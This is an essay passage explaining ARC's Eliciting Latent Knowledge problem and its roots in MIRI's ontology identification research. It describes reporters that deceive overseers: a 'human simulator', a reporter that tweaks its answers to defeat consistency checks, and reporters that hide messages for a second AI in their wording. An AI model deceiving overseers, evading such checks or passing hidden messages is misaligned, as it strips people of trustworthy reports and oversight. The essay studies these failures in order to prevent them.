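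The plausibility term favors familiar concepts only by a fixed amount. Suppose people consider a strange net 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ times less plausible than the best familiar one, so its score starts 10,000 bits lower. If it forecasts each episode better by a hundredth of a bit, the scores are equal after a million episodes, and the strange net scores higher from then on. The numbers are made up, but the plausibility term stays fixed while the forecasting term grows with the data. A familiar net keeps the higher score only if it forecasts as well as the strange one, or if the developers stop early enough.

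The mismatch raises the same question that MIRI's researchers had asked about arbitrary programs. Like the scorer Soares imagined, the vault's developers can inspect every part of a model that makes excellent forecasts, but they need to know which part, if any, corresponds to the diamond. Christiano and colleagues call this part of ELK "ontology identification". Here the predictor makes inferences in a probabilistic model, and the main difficulty is matching that model with the human one.

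They don't regard the position as hopeless. They compare it to receiving the code for a simulation of our universe from the aliens who run it, along with a computer to run it on and a program that turns the result into video. People might have needed tens of thousands of years to discover those rules by themselves. With the code, they might match it to everyday life in a few years, and the right match might be obvious once they found it.

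This comparison supports some optimism, but it doesn't provide a method. Christiano and colleagues want to describe a procedure people could use to recognize the right match for any net they might receive, even if nobody ever had time to carry it out. Such a description could be used as a test when training a reporter. Without it, developers can only label the cases they understand and train on those labels, which could again produce a human simulator, though one that uses the best net people can understand. Christiano and colleagues therefore give up on better data as a complete solution and look for ways to penalize the human simulator for its complexity or its computation.

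### New physics, new abstractions and messy models

The easiest mismatch to imagine is a change in physics, as with AIXI-atomic. People might describe the world as solid bodies and fluids while the AI represents it as atoms, or people might use today's particle physics while the AI uses vibrating strings. Christiano and colleagues find this a useful source of simple examples but don't expect it to happen. If it did, they think people would have a good chance of coping, because science may be more efficient than gradient descent at working out how new structures give rise to old ones. They also expect a suitable penalty could pick out the right translation fairly easily.

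A mismatch can also arise when an AI uses higher-level concepts than people do. It might make long-term forecasts from unfamiliar principles about how ideas spread through societies, without representing what any individual wants or believes. It should still be able to predict what individuals will say, since its principles have consequences for them. But if developers asked it what somebody really wanted, it might predict what a person would answer.

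Christiano and colleagues worry most about models that are neither higher-level nor lower-level than ours. In such a messy model, rules of thumb about how to think might be inseparable from beliefs about the world, or the model might reason directly from a great many correlations that form no hierarchy. Unlike Yudkowsky's multi-level maps, a messy model has no level at which a programmer could define a goal. It could also arise without a scientific revolution, because an ordinary network could reason this way about ordinary rooms.

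They acknowledge that they have little evidence for this worry. Apart from the uninterpreted computations in large language models, they mainly offer the suspicion that people who expect AI systems to think in familiar ways lack imagination. A possibility is enough under the rules of the game, but a forecast of what training will produce needs more support. The report gives no example of a trained network that dropped a familiar concept and predicted better as a result.

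The messy case also makes the breaker's rules harder to meet. To win, the breaker has to show that the model knows the diamond is gone, and one sign of this is a feature of the model's computation that correlates with the diamond's absence. Such a feature is harder to identify in a stranger model. Friedl and colleagues avoid the difficulty by assuming that the agent and its developers use the same set of variables. They ask what would count as an honest answer to a question about a variable that matches nothing in the agent's world-model.

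For tampering, Christiano and colleagues can argue that a predictor couldn't forecast the faked picture without somehow inferring the interference. That is a good reason to think the information is somewhere in the model, but there may be no function that extracts it and is simple enough for training to find.

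## What the restatement kept and what it set aside

Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that ELK still contains MIRI's older problem. They write that readers who think ELK is important should give much of the credit to researchers at MIRI, who were interested in it much earlier. They call the move from utility rebinding to training a predictor "mostly a framing difference". In announcing the report, ARC says its main contribution is a range of possible approaches and a more precise discussion of why the problem is hard.

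They even considered calling the report "narrow ontology identification", but decided against it after talking to other alignment researchers, including some at MIRI. The focus had shifted enough to justify a new term, and they wanted one that would mean more to people who work on machine learning.

### The two problems side by side

De Blanc, Soares and Yudkowsky each assumed something different about the machine, so the older problem has no agreed statement. The table compares their versions with ELK.

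| | Ontology identification, 2011–2015 | Eliciting latent knowledge, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| What researchers want | A utility function that refers to the right things | Honest answers to questions in ordinary language |
| What they start from | A goal written in an old model, or a description of diamond | Labels from people who understand some of the cases |
| What changes | The agent's world-model, while its goal should stay the same | The plans, which become too complicated for people to follow |
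| What is inside the machine | Finite-state models for de Blanc, any program for Soares and Yudkowsky | Whatever gradient descent finds, with a Bayes net as the test case |
| What counts as failure | The agent pursues the wrong thing or can't plan at all | The model gives an answer that it knows is worse than another |
| Borderline cases | Part of the problem | Left out |
| Computing power | Unlimited in the diamond problem | Little more than for training without safeguards |

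The change from goals to answers makes less difference than the first row suggests, because the vault's owner uses the answers to choose plans. Suppose a reporter wrongly approves one bad plan in 10,000. A search that considers a million bad plans will find about 100 that the reporter approves, and it may select them over good plans if faking a good video is easier than guarding a diamond. The diamond maximizer exploited small mistakes at the edge of a concept in the same way.

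ELK is also broader than ontology identification in that Christiano and colleagues state it for any network, loss function and training algorithm. The network need not be a predictor, and could instead be an agent that learned to act by trial and error. A solution adds an output that answers questions and changes the training accordingly. The new network must do the original task about as well and as fast as the old one, and it must not give an answer that it unambiguously knows is worse than another.

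The older research began with the possibility that a machine would replace its model. A similar change could still happen in the restatement, even though developers train the vault's predictor before they read it. They may have to train it in stages, on increasingly sophisticated plans, because a predictor that has seen only simple plans can't forecast the results of complicated ones. Christiano and colleagues mention this in a footnote and don't think it affects their arguments. At each stage, however, the predictor's internal variables may shift, and a direct translator fitted to the old ones may then produce gibberish. Yudkowsky's programmer similarly had to find carbon again after the machine reorganized its model. Developers could train a new reporter at each stage if they have a method that works for any predictor.

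### A predictor that learns while it runs

A model can also change during a single prediction. Christiano and colleagues are less confident than MIRI's researchers were that a trained system contains anything like a world-model. A network might also have become a learner or planner itself. They call this learned optimization and regard it as the second main difficulty in ELK.

Suppose the predictor trains a small model of how the objects in one particular room collide, which might represent the diamond rolling under a cabinet. A reporter that can translate the main network may not be able to translate this small model, which didn't exist when the developers trained the reporter. The reporter would have to work out a new translation while answering the question. If it searches for any translation that produces the answers a person would give, the result is a human simulator inside the reporter.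 This resembles an ontological crisis, since the machine has acquired a new model that nobody has connected to human concepts.

In another version, the predictor contains a planner that uses its own model of the world to decide what to compute on a scratchpad. Knowledge could then reside in the planner's model or in any program it writes on the pad. Christiano and colleagues have three tentative ideas for such cases:

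- People could learn the inner model themselves through imitative generalization and then apply ELK to it directly.
- The reporter could supply a certificate, meaning evidence that it reached its answer by a trustworthy procedure.
- A good enough method for the outer network might carry over to the inner one unchanged.

They have postponed this work because they expect any solution to build on one for the simpler case. They can't say whether ontology identification makes up 50 percent or 5 percent of the remaining difficulty of ELK. They also can't clearly separate the two difficulties, which is another reason they preferred the broader problem. They concede that, because ELK is broader, solving it may require solving many other problems too, and that ontology identification might be more productive to work on.

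Christiano came to ontology identification through learned optimization. He had been considering a more ominous failure, in which gradient descent produces a capable agent with its own goals. One response was to learn what this agent knows without training the agent, and to let people use that knowledge. But even with the agent's model of the world, people couldn't tell whether its proposed actions were dangerous, because they couldn't find anything they cared about in the model.

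### Miasma, a chair and a ship

The restatement mainly leaves out borderline cases, such as carbon-14 or the chimpanzee. *Narrow elicitation* covers only questions that already mean something to people and that would have an unambiguous answer for anyone who understood what was happening. The model doesn't have to teach anybody a new concept, and it may describe an event beyond human understanding as chance, as long as people can't ask about that event.

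Christiano and colleagues use several difficult cases to show where the limits are. In one, an AI knows that viruses cause the flu, while the people asking it questions believe in miasma, a kind of bad air. Ten people fall ill after a party. If asked whether there was miasma at the party, the AI should preferably say yes, because people use the word for whatever causes such clusters of illness. If a terrorist had poisoned the guests instead, it should say no, since the poisoning only happened to produce the same pattern.

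They would never count a wrong answer about miasma against a training method, because the concept is too poor to settle many questions. Even a correct answer may be of little use. People who hear that there was miasma at the party may try to get rid of bad smells, and narrow elicitation doesn't require the AI to mention viruses.

In another case, an AI represents the world as constantly changing fields, and someone asks it whether the chair in the room is the one she sat on a minute ago. It should say yes, even if its model contains no lasting objects, because for her the chair's persistence explains why it looks the same. But if somebody has swapped the chair for a carefully chosen copy, the answer "it's the same chair, and nothing has happened to it" is plainly wrong.

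It is less clear what to say if somebody replaced the chair piece by piece within that minute. This is a fast version of the ship of Theseus, the puzzle about a ship whose planks people replace one at a time over many years. Whether or not the result is "the same" chair, it would be wrong to say that nothing had happened to it. Christiano and colleagues don't much mind how the AI answers the question of sameness. They want to know why the object looks the same. The ship does because people chose similar planks.

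They apply the same test to people. Suppose someone asks Bob for a random number, and tiny machines in his brain influence him to pick 7. The AI may call the choice random, because nobody has a more detailed explanation in mind. But if Bob says that Paris is the capital of France, people assume he knows it. If a machine has replaced that part of his brain and computes the answer for him, the AI would be wrong to say that he learned it in school.

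Asking about causes can also avoid some borderline questions. Suppose an AI has to put a strawberry on a plate. Nobody can say exactly which arrangements of atoms count as strawberries, but people can ask whether the object came from a strawberry plant, and whether that plant grew from another plant's seed. They can keep going back until they reach a plant that existed before the AI did anything unusual, where the answer is no longer in doubt.

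This works for protecting or fetching things that already exist, but not for Yudkowsky's diamond maximizer, which has to make nearly all of its diamond from other materials. The diamond it made would have no ordinary history, so somebody would still have to decide what counts as diamond. Narrow elicitation therefore gives up part of what MIRI's researchers wanted, and the question is whether people need that part.

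### How narrow answers might be enough

A narrow reporter can't say whether a plan is good. Christiano and colleagues nevertheless think there is a good chance that narrow answers would be enough for safety. If AI systems keep people safe and give them room to become wiser, people can settle the hard questions about what they want later. In an appendix, they sketch a utility function that would put this into practice:

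1. A person asks the AI about the various versions of herself that could exist in 24 hours, depending on what it does. Has she eaten? Is she hurt? Is she really the person on camera? She picks the version she would most trust to make further decisions.
2. The AI predicts which later version that person would pick after asking the same kind of questions, and repeats this step many times. Any of them may also choose somebody else.
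3. The AI takes the action that it predicts the last person in the sequence would like best.

Each person judges only her immediate future, where narrow answers are useful. Later people in the sequence have had time to learn what the first doesn't yet understand. The AI doesn't have to determine what a good world is, but it must predict how people would try to find out. The person who judges a possible future also shouldn't live in it, because otherwise the AI could improve its score by making the inhabitants easy to please.

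Christiano and colleagues present this as a rough illustration and list several assumptions behind it. The case for leaving out the borderline questions depends on these assumptions, so each is worth checking.

**The restatement assumes that good futures contain few borderline cases.** If it has become unclear whether people are alive, healthy or happy, the argument goes, something has already gone wrong. That is a sensible rule for an AI that nobody fully trusts, but it would also make people suspicious of some things they want. For example, one of the listed warning signs is that tiny computers control some of a person's neurons, which might also be true of an implant that repairs a damaged brain. A cautious person could put off such treatments until she understood them better, so the assumption would mostly cause delay.

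**Protecting people takes few resources.** An AI must be able to keep people safe and fairly happy while it carries out complicated plans to gain influence on their behalf. Whether it can do so depends on whether protection slows its growth every year or uses resources only once. Suppose a rival AI uses no resources to protect people and grows its resources by 10 percent a year, while the protective AI grows its own by 9 percent. If they start equal, the protective AI has only 63 percent of its rival's resources after 50 years. Using resources on protection only once, at the start, would matter much less. Christiano and colleagues don't estimate how many resources protection would take.

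**People can wait.** For a long time, the AI would do only what today's moral views clearly require and leave the rest to later generations. This is reasonable if the AI can keep their options open, but it may not know which options matter. For example, jade is two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which people in 1763 couldn't tell apart. Suppose an AI of that time had a plan that would turn the world's jadeite into nephrite. A narrow reporter would correctly report that the jade was still there. If later generations cared only about jadeite, they would already have lost it.

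**The AI can predict what people will say.** Christiano and colleagues don't expect it to predict the views of distant generations in any detail. They think it needs to know little more than that people will dislike being powerless, and an AI clever enough to compete for power should be able to work that out. Knowing this may be enough to make it gather resources for them, but it would save the jadeite only if the AI also treated every irreversible change as a possible loss.

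**People choose their successors sensibly.** Small mistakes could add up over a long sequence of choices. If each choice had a 1 in 10,000 chance of going irreversibly wrong, the chance of getting through 10,000 of them would be about 37 percent. Christiano and colleagues reply that life without AI carries the same risk, since what people do today affects who they will be tomorrow. That reply is fair for ordinary mistakes, many of which people later correct, but it doesn't cover mistakes that somebody has planned.

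### Manipulation that nobody can see

In Christiano and colleagues' example of a planned mistake, someone who wants the world full of paperclips designs a ten-second advertisement that leads a viewer to decide, five years later, to devote her life to making them. She never notices anything wrong. A narrow reporter can't warn her, because it doesn't distinguish between chance and a clever plan that works for reasons she can't understand.

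Their remedy is to compare many possible futures. Before she watches anything, she has no strong preference among, say, 1,000 advertisements. If 999 would leave her indifferent to paperclips and one would make her love them, averaging over all 1,000 gives that love almost no weight. This doesn't require anyone to detect the manipulation or understand how it works.

The average can also go wrong. People think clearly in the air they are used to, but they might slowly go mad in most other mixtures of gases. An AI that averaged over every possible atmosphere would then treat madness as the normal result. Christiano and colleagues would therefore give more weight to conditions like those people are adapted to. They don't want the AI simply to prefer whatever would happen by default, because an opponent may have arranged the default.

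To take these averages, the AI must say what would have happened if it or an opponent had acted differently. Christiano and colleagues think this may remain an open problem even after someone solves narrow ELK. So narrow elicitation avoids the question of what should count as a person or a diamond, but the argument that it is enough for safety raises other questions. Christiano and colleagues would still start with the narrow problem, because they know of no method that solves even this one.

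### Whether there is a right translation to find

Even an unambiguous question may have no answer in the model's own terms, and Christiano and colleagues admit they can't specify the translating functions in general. They think a better philosophical account of this might help solve ELK but may not be necessary. To reject a training method, they only need one case where everybody can see what the right translation would be.

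They build such a case from the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. At each step, a live cell with two or three live neighbors survives, a dead cell with exactly three live neighbors comes to life, and every other cell is dead. The predictor uses these rules to assign probabilities to possible histories of the whole grid. The people in the example see only the number of live cells in each 1,000-by-1,000 block, and they explain changes in these counts by positing objects, such as a "D", which has size 5 and moves diagonally.

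A D corresponds to a precise pattern of five cells. To find the probability that a D is at a certain place and time, the direct translator adds up the probabilities of all the histories that have the pattern there. If the predictor allows three histories, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and only the first and last contain the pattern there, the answer is 0.7. This answer is certainly right, even though people could never check it against their own observations.

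The example shows that a right translation can exist between two very different ontologies, but not that one always exists, because Christiano and colleagues chose objects that match patterns of cells. Even here, the people's concept of an "active" region is harder to translate. They call a region active when its numbers grow and shrink in a way they can't explain. The word describes their confusion as much as anything in the grid, so it isn't obvious which patterns of cells it should cover.

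Christiano and colleagues would like to explain what makes a translation right by turning their intuition about a shared reality into a hypothesis they can test for each reporter. This helps only if the predictor's model has parts that match the human's, which may not be true of the messy models that worry them most.

### Where knowledge of human values would come from

The LessWrong discussion of automated ontology identification, which dates from 2022, raises a different doubt. It supposes that somebody has solved ELK and asks what would follow. Take a yes-or-no question, such as whether the diamond is in the vault, and a set of easy cases that people can always answer correctly. A solution must then find a reporter with two properties:

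- It is *conservative*: it never answers yes when the truth is no, though it may answer no when the truth is yes.
- It is *helpful*: it answers yes in at least one case outside the easy set.

If such a reporter outputs yes for a case outside the easy set, the correct answer must be yes. Developers can therefore add that case to the easy set, train a new predictor and reporter on the larger set, and repeat. They keep all the reporters and take the answer to be yes if any of them outputs yes. As long as they can always find a suitable predictor, they can continue until the set contains every case whose correct answer is yes. At that point the combined system, which started from a few easy cases, answers every case correctly.

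This result seems too good. Some cases will be so unfamiliar that people would have to adjust their concepts first, and how they do that depends on what they want the concepts for. When an experienced but unlicensed pilot from abroad came to a paragliding event, the organizers had to decide how to fit him into their division between licensed and unlicensed pilots. Several ways would have been reasonable, and they chose according to their purposes. A system that could make such choices correctly would need to know a lot about human purposes, but the easy cases concerned only plain facts, so it is unclear where the system would have learned about those purposes.

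The construction may add only a single case each round, and nobody has shown that it would ever cover them all. It also depends on reporters that never wrongly say yes. If each new reporter had a 1 percent chance of introducing such a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake in 100 rounds would be about 63 percent, and later reporters would learn from it. The discussion isn't offered as a proof that ELK is impossible.

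A more basic reply is that a true answer doesn't have to exist in every case. If somebody takes the diamond apart and rebuilds it atom by atom, a reporter could answer "ambiguous". It would have to recognize the easy cases, solve some of the hard but clear ones, and decline to answer the rest. The vault's AI could then look for a plan that gets a clear yes and avoid the others. Narrow elicitation already requires this, which keeps the process out of cases where people would have to choose a meaning.

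The reply is that a reporter can't know where to stop unless it knows what people care about. If an operation turned a pet dog into its mirror image, down to the molecules, its organs would all look healthy, but it couldn't digest any food on Earth and would starve. Moving or rotating the dog would do no harm, and neither would mirroring a diamond. Someone who had never heard of left-handed and right-handed molecules would see no reason to treat mirroring the dog differently from rotating it.

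But the dog example isn't ambiguous in the way the atom-by-atom diamond is. "Will the dog be able to eat?" is an ordinary question, and a narrow reporter could answer it. The owner only has to think to ask it, or to look at the dog a week later, as the utility function described above would let her do. A reporter also doesn't have to find the exact point where a concept stops applying. It can stop using the concept before that point, though this would rule out some harmless plans.

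The puzzle also assumes that all the system's information about human purposes must come from the labeled examples, but the predictor has learned from far more data than that. If its data include people, it probably has a good model of how they behave, as Christiano and colleagues point out, and their behavior is evidence of what they care about. So the predictor could well contain information about human purposes. But a reporter that uses the predictor's model of people to work out what they mean by a question can just as easily use it to predict what they would answer.

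### Dictionaries that make every answer true

Mathematical logic gives another reason to doubt that training would find the right translation, even if one exists. Logicians use "model" to mean a collection of objects and a dictionary that connects words to them. It is a model of a given set of sentences if the dictionary makes them all true. Gödel's completeness theorem of 1929 implies that every consistent set of sentences in first-order logic, the standard formal language for statements about objects and their properties, has a model. It is therefore usually easy to make sentences true by choosing the dictionary to suit them.

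Training a reporter looks like the same exercise. The sentences are the human's answers, the objects are the predictor's internal variables, and gradient descent searches for a dictionary that makes the answers true. In the four-node vault, "the diamond is there" could refer to the diamond node or to the picture node, because both readings make every answer true as long as nobody tampers with the camera.

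A guarantee of honesty wouldn't help, because a reporter could faithfully pass on the value of every variable its dictionary picks out while using a dictionary in which "diamond" means the picture, or something stranger. In an extreme case, it could first work out what a person would answer and then build a dictionary that makes this answer true. It would technically be a translator but would give the same answers as a human simulator.

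This is a danger when the dictionary is large enough to fit any answers. If people have answered 10,000 yes-or-no questions, a dictionary with 10,000 entries, each of which developers can set independently to fix one answer, can reproduce any set of answers. Matching the human's answers would then be no evidence about the predictor. Christiano and colleagues have the same worry about interpreting networks by hand. They think that if the right translation is more complicated than the predictor itself, a reporter could easily make up whatever structure people hope to find.

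A single short dictionary that has to work for every question is much harder to fake, and so is one that must stay correct when people change something inside the predictor. The objection therefore leaves open that some translations are better than others, but it does show that true-sounding answers are not enough to identify the intended one. The possibility of a human simulator had already suggested this. The problem resembles the indeterminacy that Wentworth and Lorell trace to Quine, in which good predictions don't determine which latent variables a model uses.

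Logicians take the intended interpretation for granted and leave others to explain what makes it intended. In human language, part of the explanation is history. "Neptune" refers to the planet because astronomers gave it that name in 1846 and speakers have passed the name on ever since. A predictor's variables have a history too. Developers could examine the network throughout its training, note when a variable first responds to diamonds, and follow it from then on. This would need much better tools for interpreting networks, and it could fail if the network suddenly reorganized itself, in which case de Blanc's ontological crisis would return.

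### What earlier researchers made of it

The earlier researchers had somewhat different reasons for working on the problem, which Christiano and colleagues mostly treat as differences of emphasis. They consider Wentworth's pointers problem essentially equivalent to ontology identification, with a focus midway between the older work and ELK. They also cite his view that outer alignment, the task of finding an objective that would be safe for a powerful system to pursue, "is mostly the pointer problem". In their opinion, Yudkowsky's strawberry example presents the same central difficulty as the human simulator. He worried mainly about mistakes in the labels, while they worry mainly that a model of the human may be simpler than a translation. They attribute this difference to different guesses about which part to work on first.

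The restatement set aside model splintering more deliberately. It describes model splintering as the problem of extending a partial translation that is already good enough for narrow questions, and so calls it the other half of ontology identification.

Soares is more doubtful about current research in general. In a later post, he argues that most proposals neglect what he calls the sharp left turn, the point at which an AI's abilities suddenly generalize much more widely while its alignment doesn't keep up. A reporter that had worked well until then might fail just as the predictor became far more capable. Christiano and colleagues insist on a solution that works in the worst case partly because of a similar fear, though they are fairly hopeful of finding one. His warning seems most relevant to learned optimization, where their ideas are least developed.

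Yudkowsky has been harsher, though not about ELK in particular. A LessWrong post, *elk shaving*, opens with his remark that Christiano's plans are far too complicated to succeed in practice before DeepMind ends the world. The post then asks how trusting an AI's answer to a question about tampering differs from trusting the AI not to deceive people at all. The two differ little if people have no evidence beyond the AI's answer. The goal of ELK is to find a way of training the reporter that gives people a reason to trust its answers, and neither the older work nor the restatement has supplied one.

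## Whether simplicity or naturalness picks out the right translation

Many reporters fit the same training answers, so developers need another way to choose the direct translator. Simplicity is an obvious candidate, because a dictionary in which "diamond" means the diamond seems less contrived than one in which it means whatever would convince a viewer. In their versions of this idea, Yudkowsky wanted to restrict the machine's world-model, and ARC wanted to penalize complicated reporters.

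### A language with a category for diamonds

On Arbital, Yudkowsky suggested replacing AIXI's arbitrary programs with a narrower language in which every hypothesis consists of objects, causal relations between them, and a hierarchy of categories based on similarity. The language could still be general enough to account for any sensor readings a computer could produce. He hoped that the simplest good description of our world in this language would already contain diamonds as a category, perhaps number 803,844 on a long list. A programmer who knew the language could then search the list for that category.

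The programmer could search for things bonded to four similar things, or for whatever causes pictures of diamonds. The second search needs a language that represents causes. Yudkowsky's example, which he calls unrealistic, is the dynamic Bayesian network, a Bayes net that repeats its structure at every time step. It can represent any program with limited memory, and its arrows give "the cause of this picture" a meaning it lacks in an arbitrary program. The search could still return a photograph of a diamond placed over the lens, because that also causes pictures of diamonds.

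Yudkowsky saw two further problems. The simplest network that fits our world might simulate some other kind of program, and the diamonds would then be hidden in that program's memory. The second problem, which he credits to Christiano, arises once a machine can reason about distant superintelligences. If one of them ran many simulations of the machine, the machine would have to conclude that this superintelligence was the most probable cause of its sensor readings. The superintelligence could then decide what "the cause of diamond pictures" referred to.

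### Penalizing complicated reporters

ARC's developers can't choose the language, because gradient descent produces the predictor. They can only influence the reporter. Christiano and colleagues would train it to minimize

loss on the training questions + λ × penalty,

where λ is a number that sets the strength of the penalty. With perfect labels, the two reporters have the same loss, so training should find whichever has the lower penalty.

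The first penalty is on complexity, which developers might measure by the size of the reporter's weights. The human simulator has to contain the human's whole Bayes net and a procedure for doing inference in it, while the direct translator needs only a function for each human concept. Developers could widen the difference by training a separate reporter for a single question, because the simulator would still need nearly everything a person knows to answer it.

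However, the simulator's size depends only on the human's net, while the translator's depends on how much the predictor's net differs from the human's. To answer how many people are in a room, a translator can be small if the predictor represents solid bodies, but must be larger if it represents molecules, and larger still if it represents atoms or fields. Christiano and colleagues don't find this sequence realistic, and it can't continue forever in a finite world, but they think other ontology mismatches could have the same effect.

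### Patterns in the Game of Life

In ARC's Game of Life example, the people who see only cell counts posit four kinds of object besides the diagonally moving D. An A has size 4 and stays still, a B has size 3 and moves back and forth, a C flickers between sizes 6 and 8, and an E has size 13 and moves in a straight line. People also know roughly how often each kind appears. For example, an active region emits a D on 2 percent of steps and an E on 0.1 percent.

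The human simulator has to store these rules. The direct translator doesn't need them, but it has to store the exact arrangement of live cells that makes up each object. With objects this small, the translator is plausibly simpler.

Suppose the objects behave the same way but consist of far more cells. The translator's patterns grow in proportion to the number of cells, while the human's rules grow more slowly, since "moves diagonally" is the same length for a big object as for a small one. Christiano and colleagues give no sizes, so the following figures are invented. Each of the five objects fills a box of *n* cells, and the translator stores one bit per cell, or 5*n* bits in all. The simulator stores 200 bits for each object's behavior and log₂ *n* bits for its size, or 1,000 + 5 log₂ *n* bits.

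| Cells in each object's box | Direct translator (bits) | Human simulator (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 125 | 1,023 |
| 100 | 500 | 1,033 |
| 208 | 1,040 | 1,039 |
| 10,000 | 50,000 | 1,066 |

The simulator becomes the simpler reporter at 208 cells, a box of about 14 by 15. Beyond that size, the penalty favors the wrong reporter, and increasing λ makes this worse. The predictor may be very simple, since its rules for the cells fit in three sentences.

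The result depends on patterns that have no short description. A big object made of many copies of a small one would take far fewer bits to describe. Christiano and colleagues consider a more general way to save space, describing an object by what people know about it and letting a search find the pattern. If the predictor represents quarks, a diamond might be described as a rare arrangement of quarks that occurs in the earth's mantle and is hard and sparkly. This resembles Yudkowsky's search for a structure with four similar neighbors. But a human simulator also agrees with everything people believe about diamonds, so the search would return it unless there were a simple way to exclude it. Christiano and colleagues don't know whether there is one.

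### Penalizing slow reporters

A penalty on computation time looks more promising. To answer even one question, the human simulator has to make inferences in the whole human net, while the direct translator can reuse inferences that the predictor has already made. Size is again a problem, because if the predictor's net has 10¹³ nodes, just looking at the relevant ones may take longer than simulating a person. In the Game of Life, the translator has to compare every cell of a large pattern.

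The translator would keep its advantage if the training questions required inferences that were hard for the simulator but that the predictor had already made. It isn't enough for the questions to be hard, since both reporters might fail to answer a question about, for example, an encrypted message. Christiano and colleagues can't rule out that somebody could design a suitable set of questions.

A related proposal penalizes the reporter for all the computation that produced the variables it reads. The translator can answer as soon as the predictor has computed that a robber takes the diamond, whereas the simulator normally has to wait for the predicted video. But the penalty can favor the wrong reporter if the robber first tampers with the camera so well that nobody could notice, and steals the diamond only if he can do so undetected. After the tampering, people will certainly believe the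 diamond is safe, although the predictor may not yet have computed whether he takes it. A reporter that stops as soon as it can show either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so is faster than the translator but gives the wrong answer.

Christiano and colleagues also consider penalizing reporters that work with many predictors, because a translator works with only one. If the developers rearranged the predictor's variables, the translator would produce gibberish, but a simulator would work with any predictor that represented video in the same way. A simulator could avoid the penalty by checking a few of the predictor's variables and giving nonsensical answers if they were not as expected. When the predictor is as simple to describe as the Game of Life, this check adds very little to the simulator's size.

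### A suspicious correlation

These penalties apply to how a reporter computes its answers. Developers can also compare its answers across many situations. A human simulator makes up the most believable story for each video separately, so its stories may contradict each other.

In Christiano and colleagues' example, a robber will steal the diamond unless the SmartVault stops him. Across all the plans under consideration, the vault stops him 1 percent of the time and tampers with the sensors to make everything look normal another 1 percent of the time. Some plans have a harmless-looking property X, such as repeatedly reading one location in the computer's memory, which corrupts neighboring locations and helps to disable the camera. The predictor accounts for this, so it gives tampering a probability of 49 percent when X is true. People can see X but don't know what it does, so they still put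 tampering at 1 percent. Both the predictor and the people give the vault a 1 percent chance of stopping the robber.

The diamond will look safe on video if either event occurs. Given X, the predictor therefore estimates about a 50 percent chance that it will look safe, while people estimate about 2 percent.

The direct translator outputs the predictor's probabilities, which are 49 percent for tampering and 1 percent for a safe diamond. If the two events are independent, the probability of both is 0.49 × 0.01, or about 0.5 percent.

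The human simulator takes the predicted video and works out what people would conclude from it:

1. The video looks reassuring in 50 percent of cases, because the simulator uses the predictor's forecast.
2. People who see a reassuring video have two explanations, which they consider equally likely beforehand, so they give each a probability of about 50 percent.
3. Over all cases with X, the simulator therefore reports tampering with probability 0.5 × 0.5, or 25 percent, and a safe diamond with the same probability.
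4. People think that both events together have a probability of 0.01 × 0.01. Once the video looks reassuring, this rises to 0.0001 / 0.0199, or about 0.5 percent.

Christiano and colleagues give 0.5 percent as the simulator's probability of both events after a reassuring video. Over all cases with X, the probability is half that, about 0.25 percent. If the two events were independent, it would be 25 percent × 25 percent, or about 6 percent. The simulator almost never reports both because either one is enough to explain the video, so a person who accepts one has no reason to suspect the other.

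People who know nothing about memory chips could notice that two apparently unrelated events hardly ever occur together in the reporter's answers, and could penalize the reporter for it. The events might not be independent, for instance if the vault had the resources for only one of them. Even then, according to Christiano and colleagues, the simulator's answers would show a stronger negative correlation than the translator's whenever people underestimate how often the video will look reassuring. When people overestimate it, the simulator's correlation would be more positive than the translator's.

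### Stories that fit together

A dishonest reporter could remove the correlation before answering. It would start from the human simulator's probabilities, look for pairs of events that simulation makes suspiciously correlated, and adjust its answers until the correlation disappeared, while keeping its answers about the video the same.

To find the required adjustment, suppose the reporter gives tampering and a safe diamond the same probability *p* and makes them independent. The chance that at least one occurs is then 2*p* − *p*², which has to equal the 50 percent of cases in which the video looks reassuring, so *p* is about 29.3 percent.

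| Reporter | Tampering | Diamond safe | Both | Both, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 49% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Human simulator | 25% | 25% | 0.25% | 6.25% |
| Adjusted simulator | 29.3% | 29.3% | 8.6% | 8.6% |

The adjusted simulator passes the check, although it reports a safe diamond about 29 times as often as it should. People might be surprised to see 29 percent when they expected 1 percent, but the translator's 49 percent for tampering would surprise them at least as much. With a little more adjustment, the dishonest simulator could even look more consistent than the honest translator.

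To cheat in this way, a reporter has to know whether people overestimate or underestimate the chance of a reassuring video. It could find out by running the predictor on many plans with property X, but that would be slow. Christiano and colleagues point out that a rough model might be enough. If the human's net has size *N*, the rough model 2*N* and the predictor's net 10¹² × *N*, then 1,000 runs of the rough model involve 2,000*N* nodes, and the predictor's net contains half a billion times as many.

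They don't regard this as a conclusive objection, because the reporter wouldn't know which other situations the developers will compare with the current one and might have to prepare for an enormous number of them. They compare this to a result in the theory of computation, in which provers try to convince a much weaker verifier that something is true. Two provers who can't communicate can convince the verifier of far more than one can, because it is so hard for them to agree on a false story in advance. Some set of checks might therefore make honesty the easiest policy. But they suspect that no set of checks rules out every false story, since people usually need a preference for simple explanations to choose between consistent stories.

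### A prize for better proposals

In January and February 2022, ARC offered prizes for new ways of training an honest reporter. It received 197 proposals, according to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*. ARC awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000. To win a prize, a proposal had to survive every counterexample ARC had published so far. ARC then described a new counterexample for each family of winning proposals.

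One popular idea was to reward a reporter whose answers change with the predictor's latent state, because only a direct translator could give different answers for two situations that produce the same video. The counterexample is a reporter that uses the latent state as a random seed, an arbitrary number that determines the result of a random choice.

In the four-node vault, a person who sees a picture of the diamond should think there is a 1 in 24 chance that it is gone. The reporter could use some digits of the latent state to pick one in 24 of these nights and answer "gone" on them. Its answers would vary with the latent state, and it would answer "gone" as often as it should, but the nights it picked would have nothing to do with the thefts. Training wouldn't expose this, because people label only cases where they are sure of the answer, and in those cases the reporter has nothing to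 choose at random. Since this reporter requires little more than an ordinary human simulator, the Alignment Research Center gave these proposals only honorable mentions.

Other entrants wanted the answers to be useful to a second AI, for example one that has to guess the predictor's internal state. Random answers would help it little. But a reporter could hide a message in its choice of words, or in its answers to questions that people can't settle, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. The second AI could decode the message while the answers looked normal to people. Entrants proposed limiting the choice of words and requiring consistent answers. ARC replied that tampering always leaves some facts open, including whether there was any tampering, and that a reporter could hide the message in its answers about those facts.

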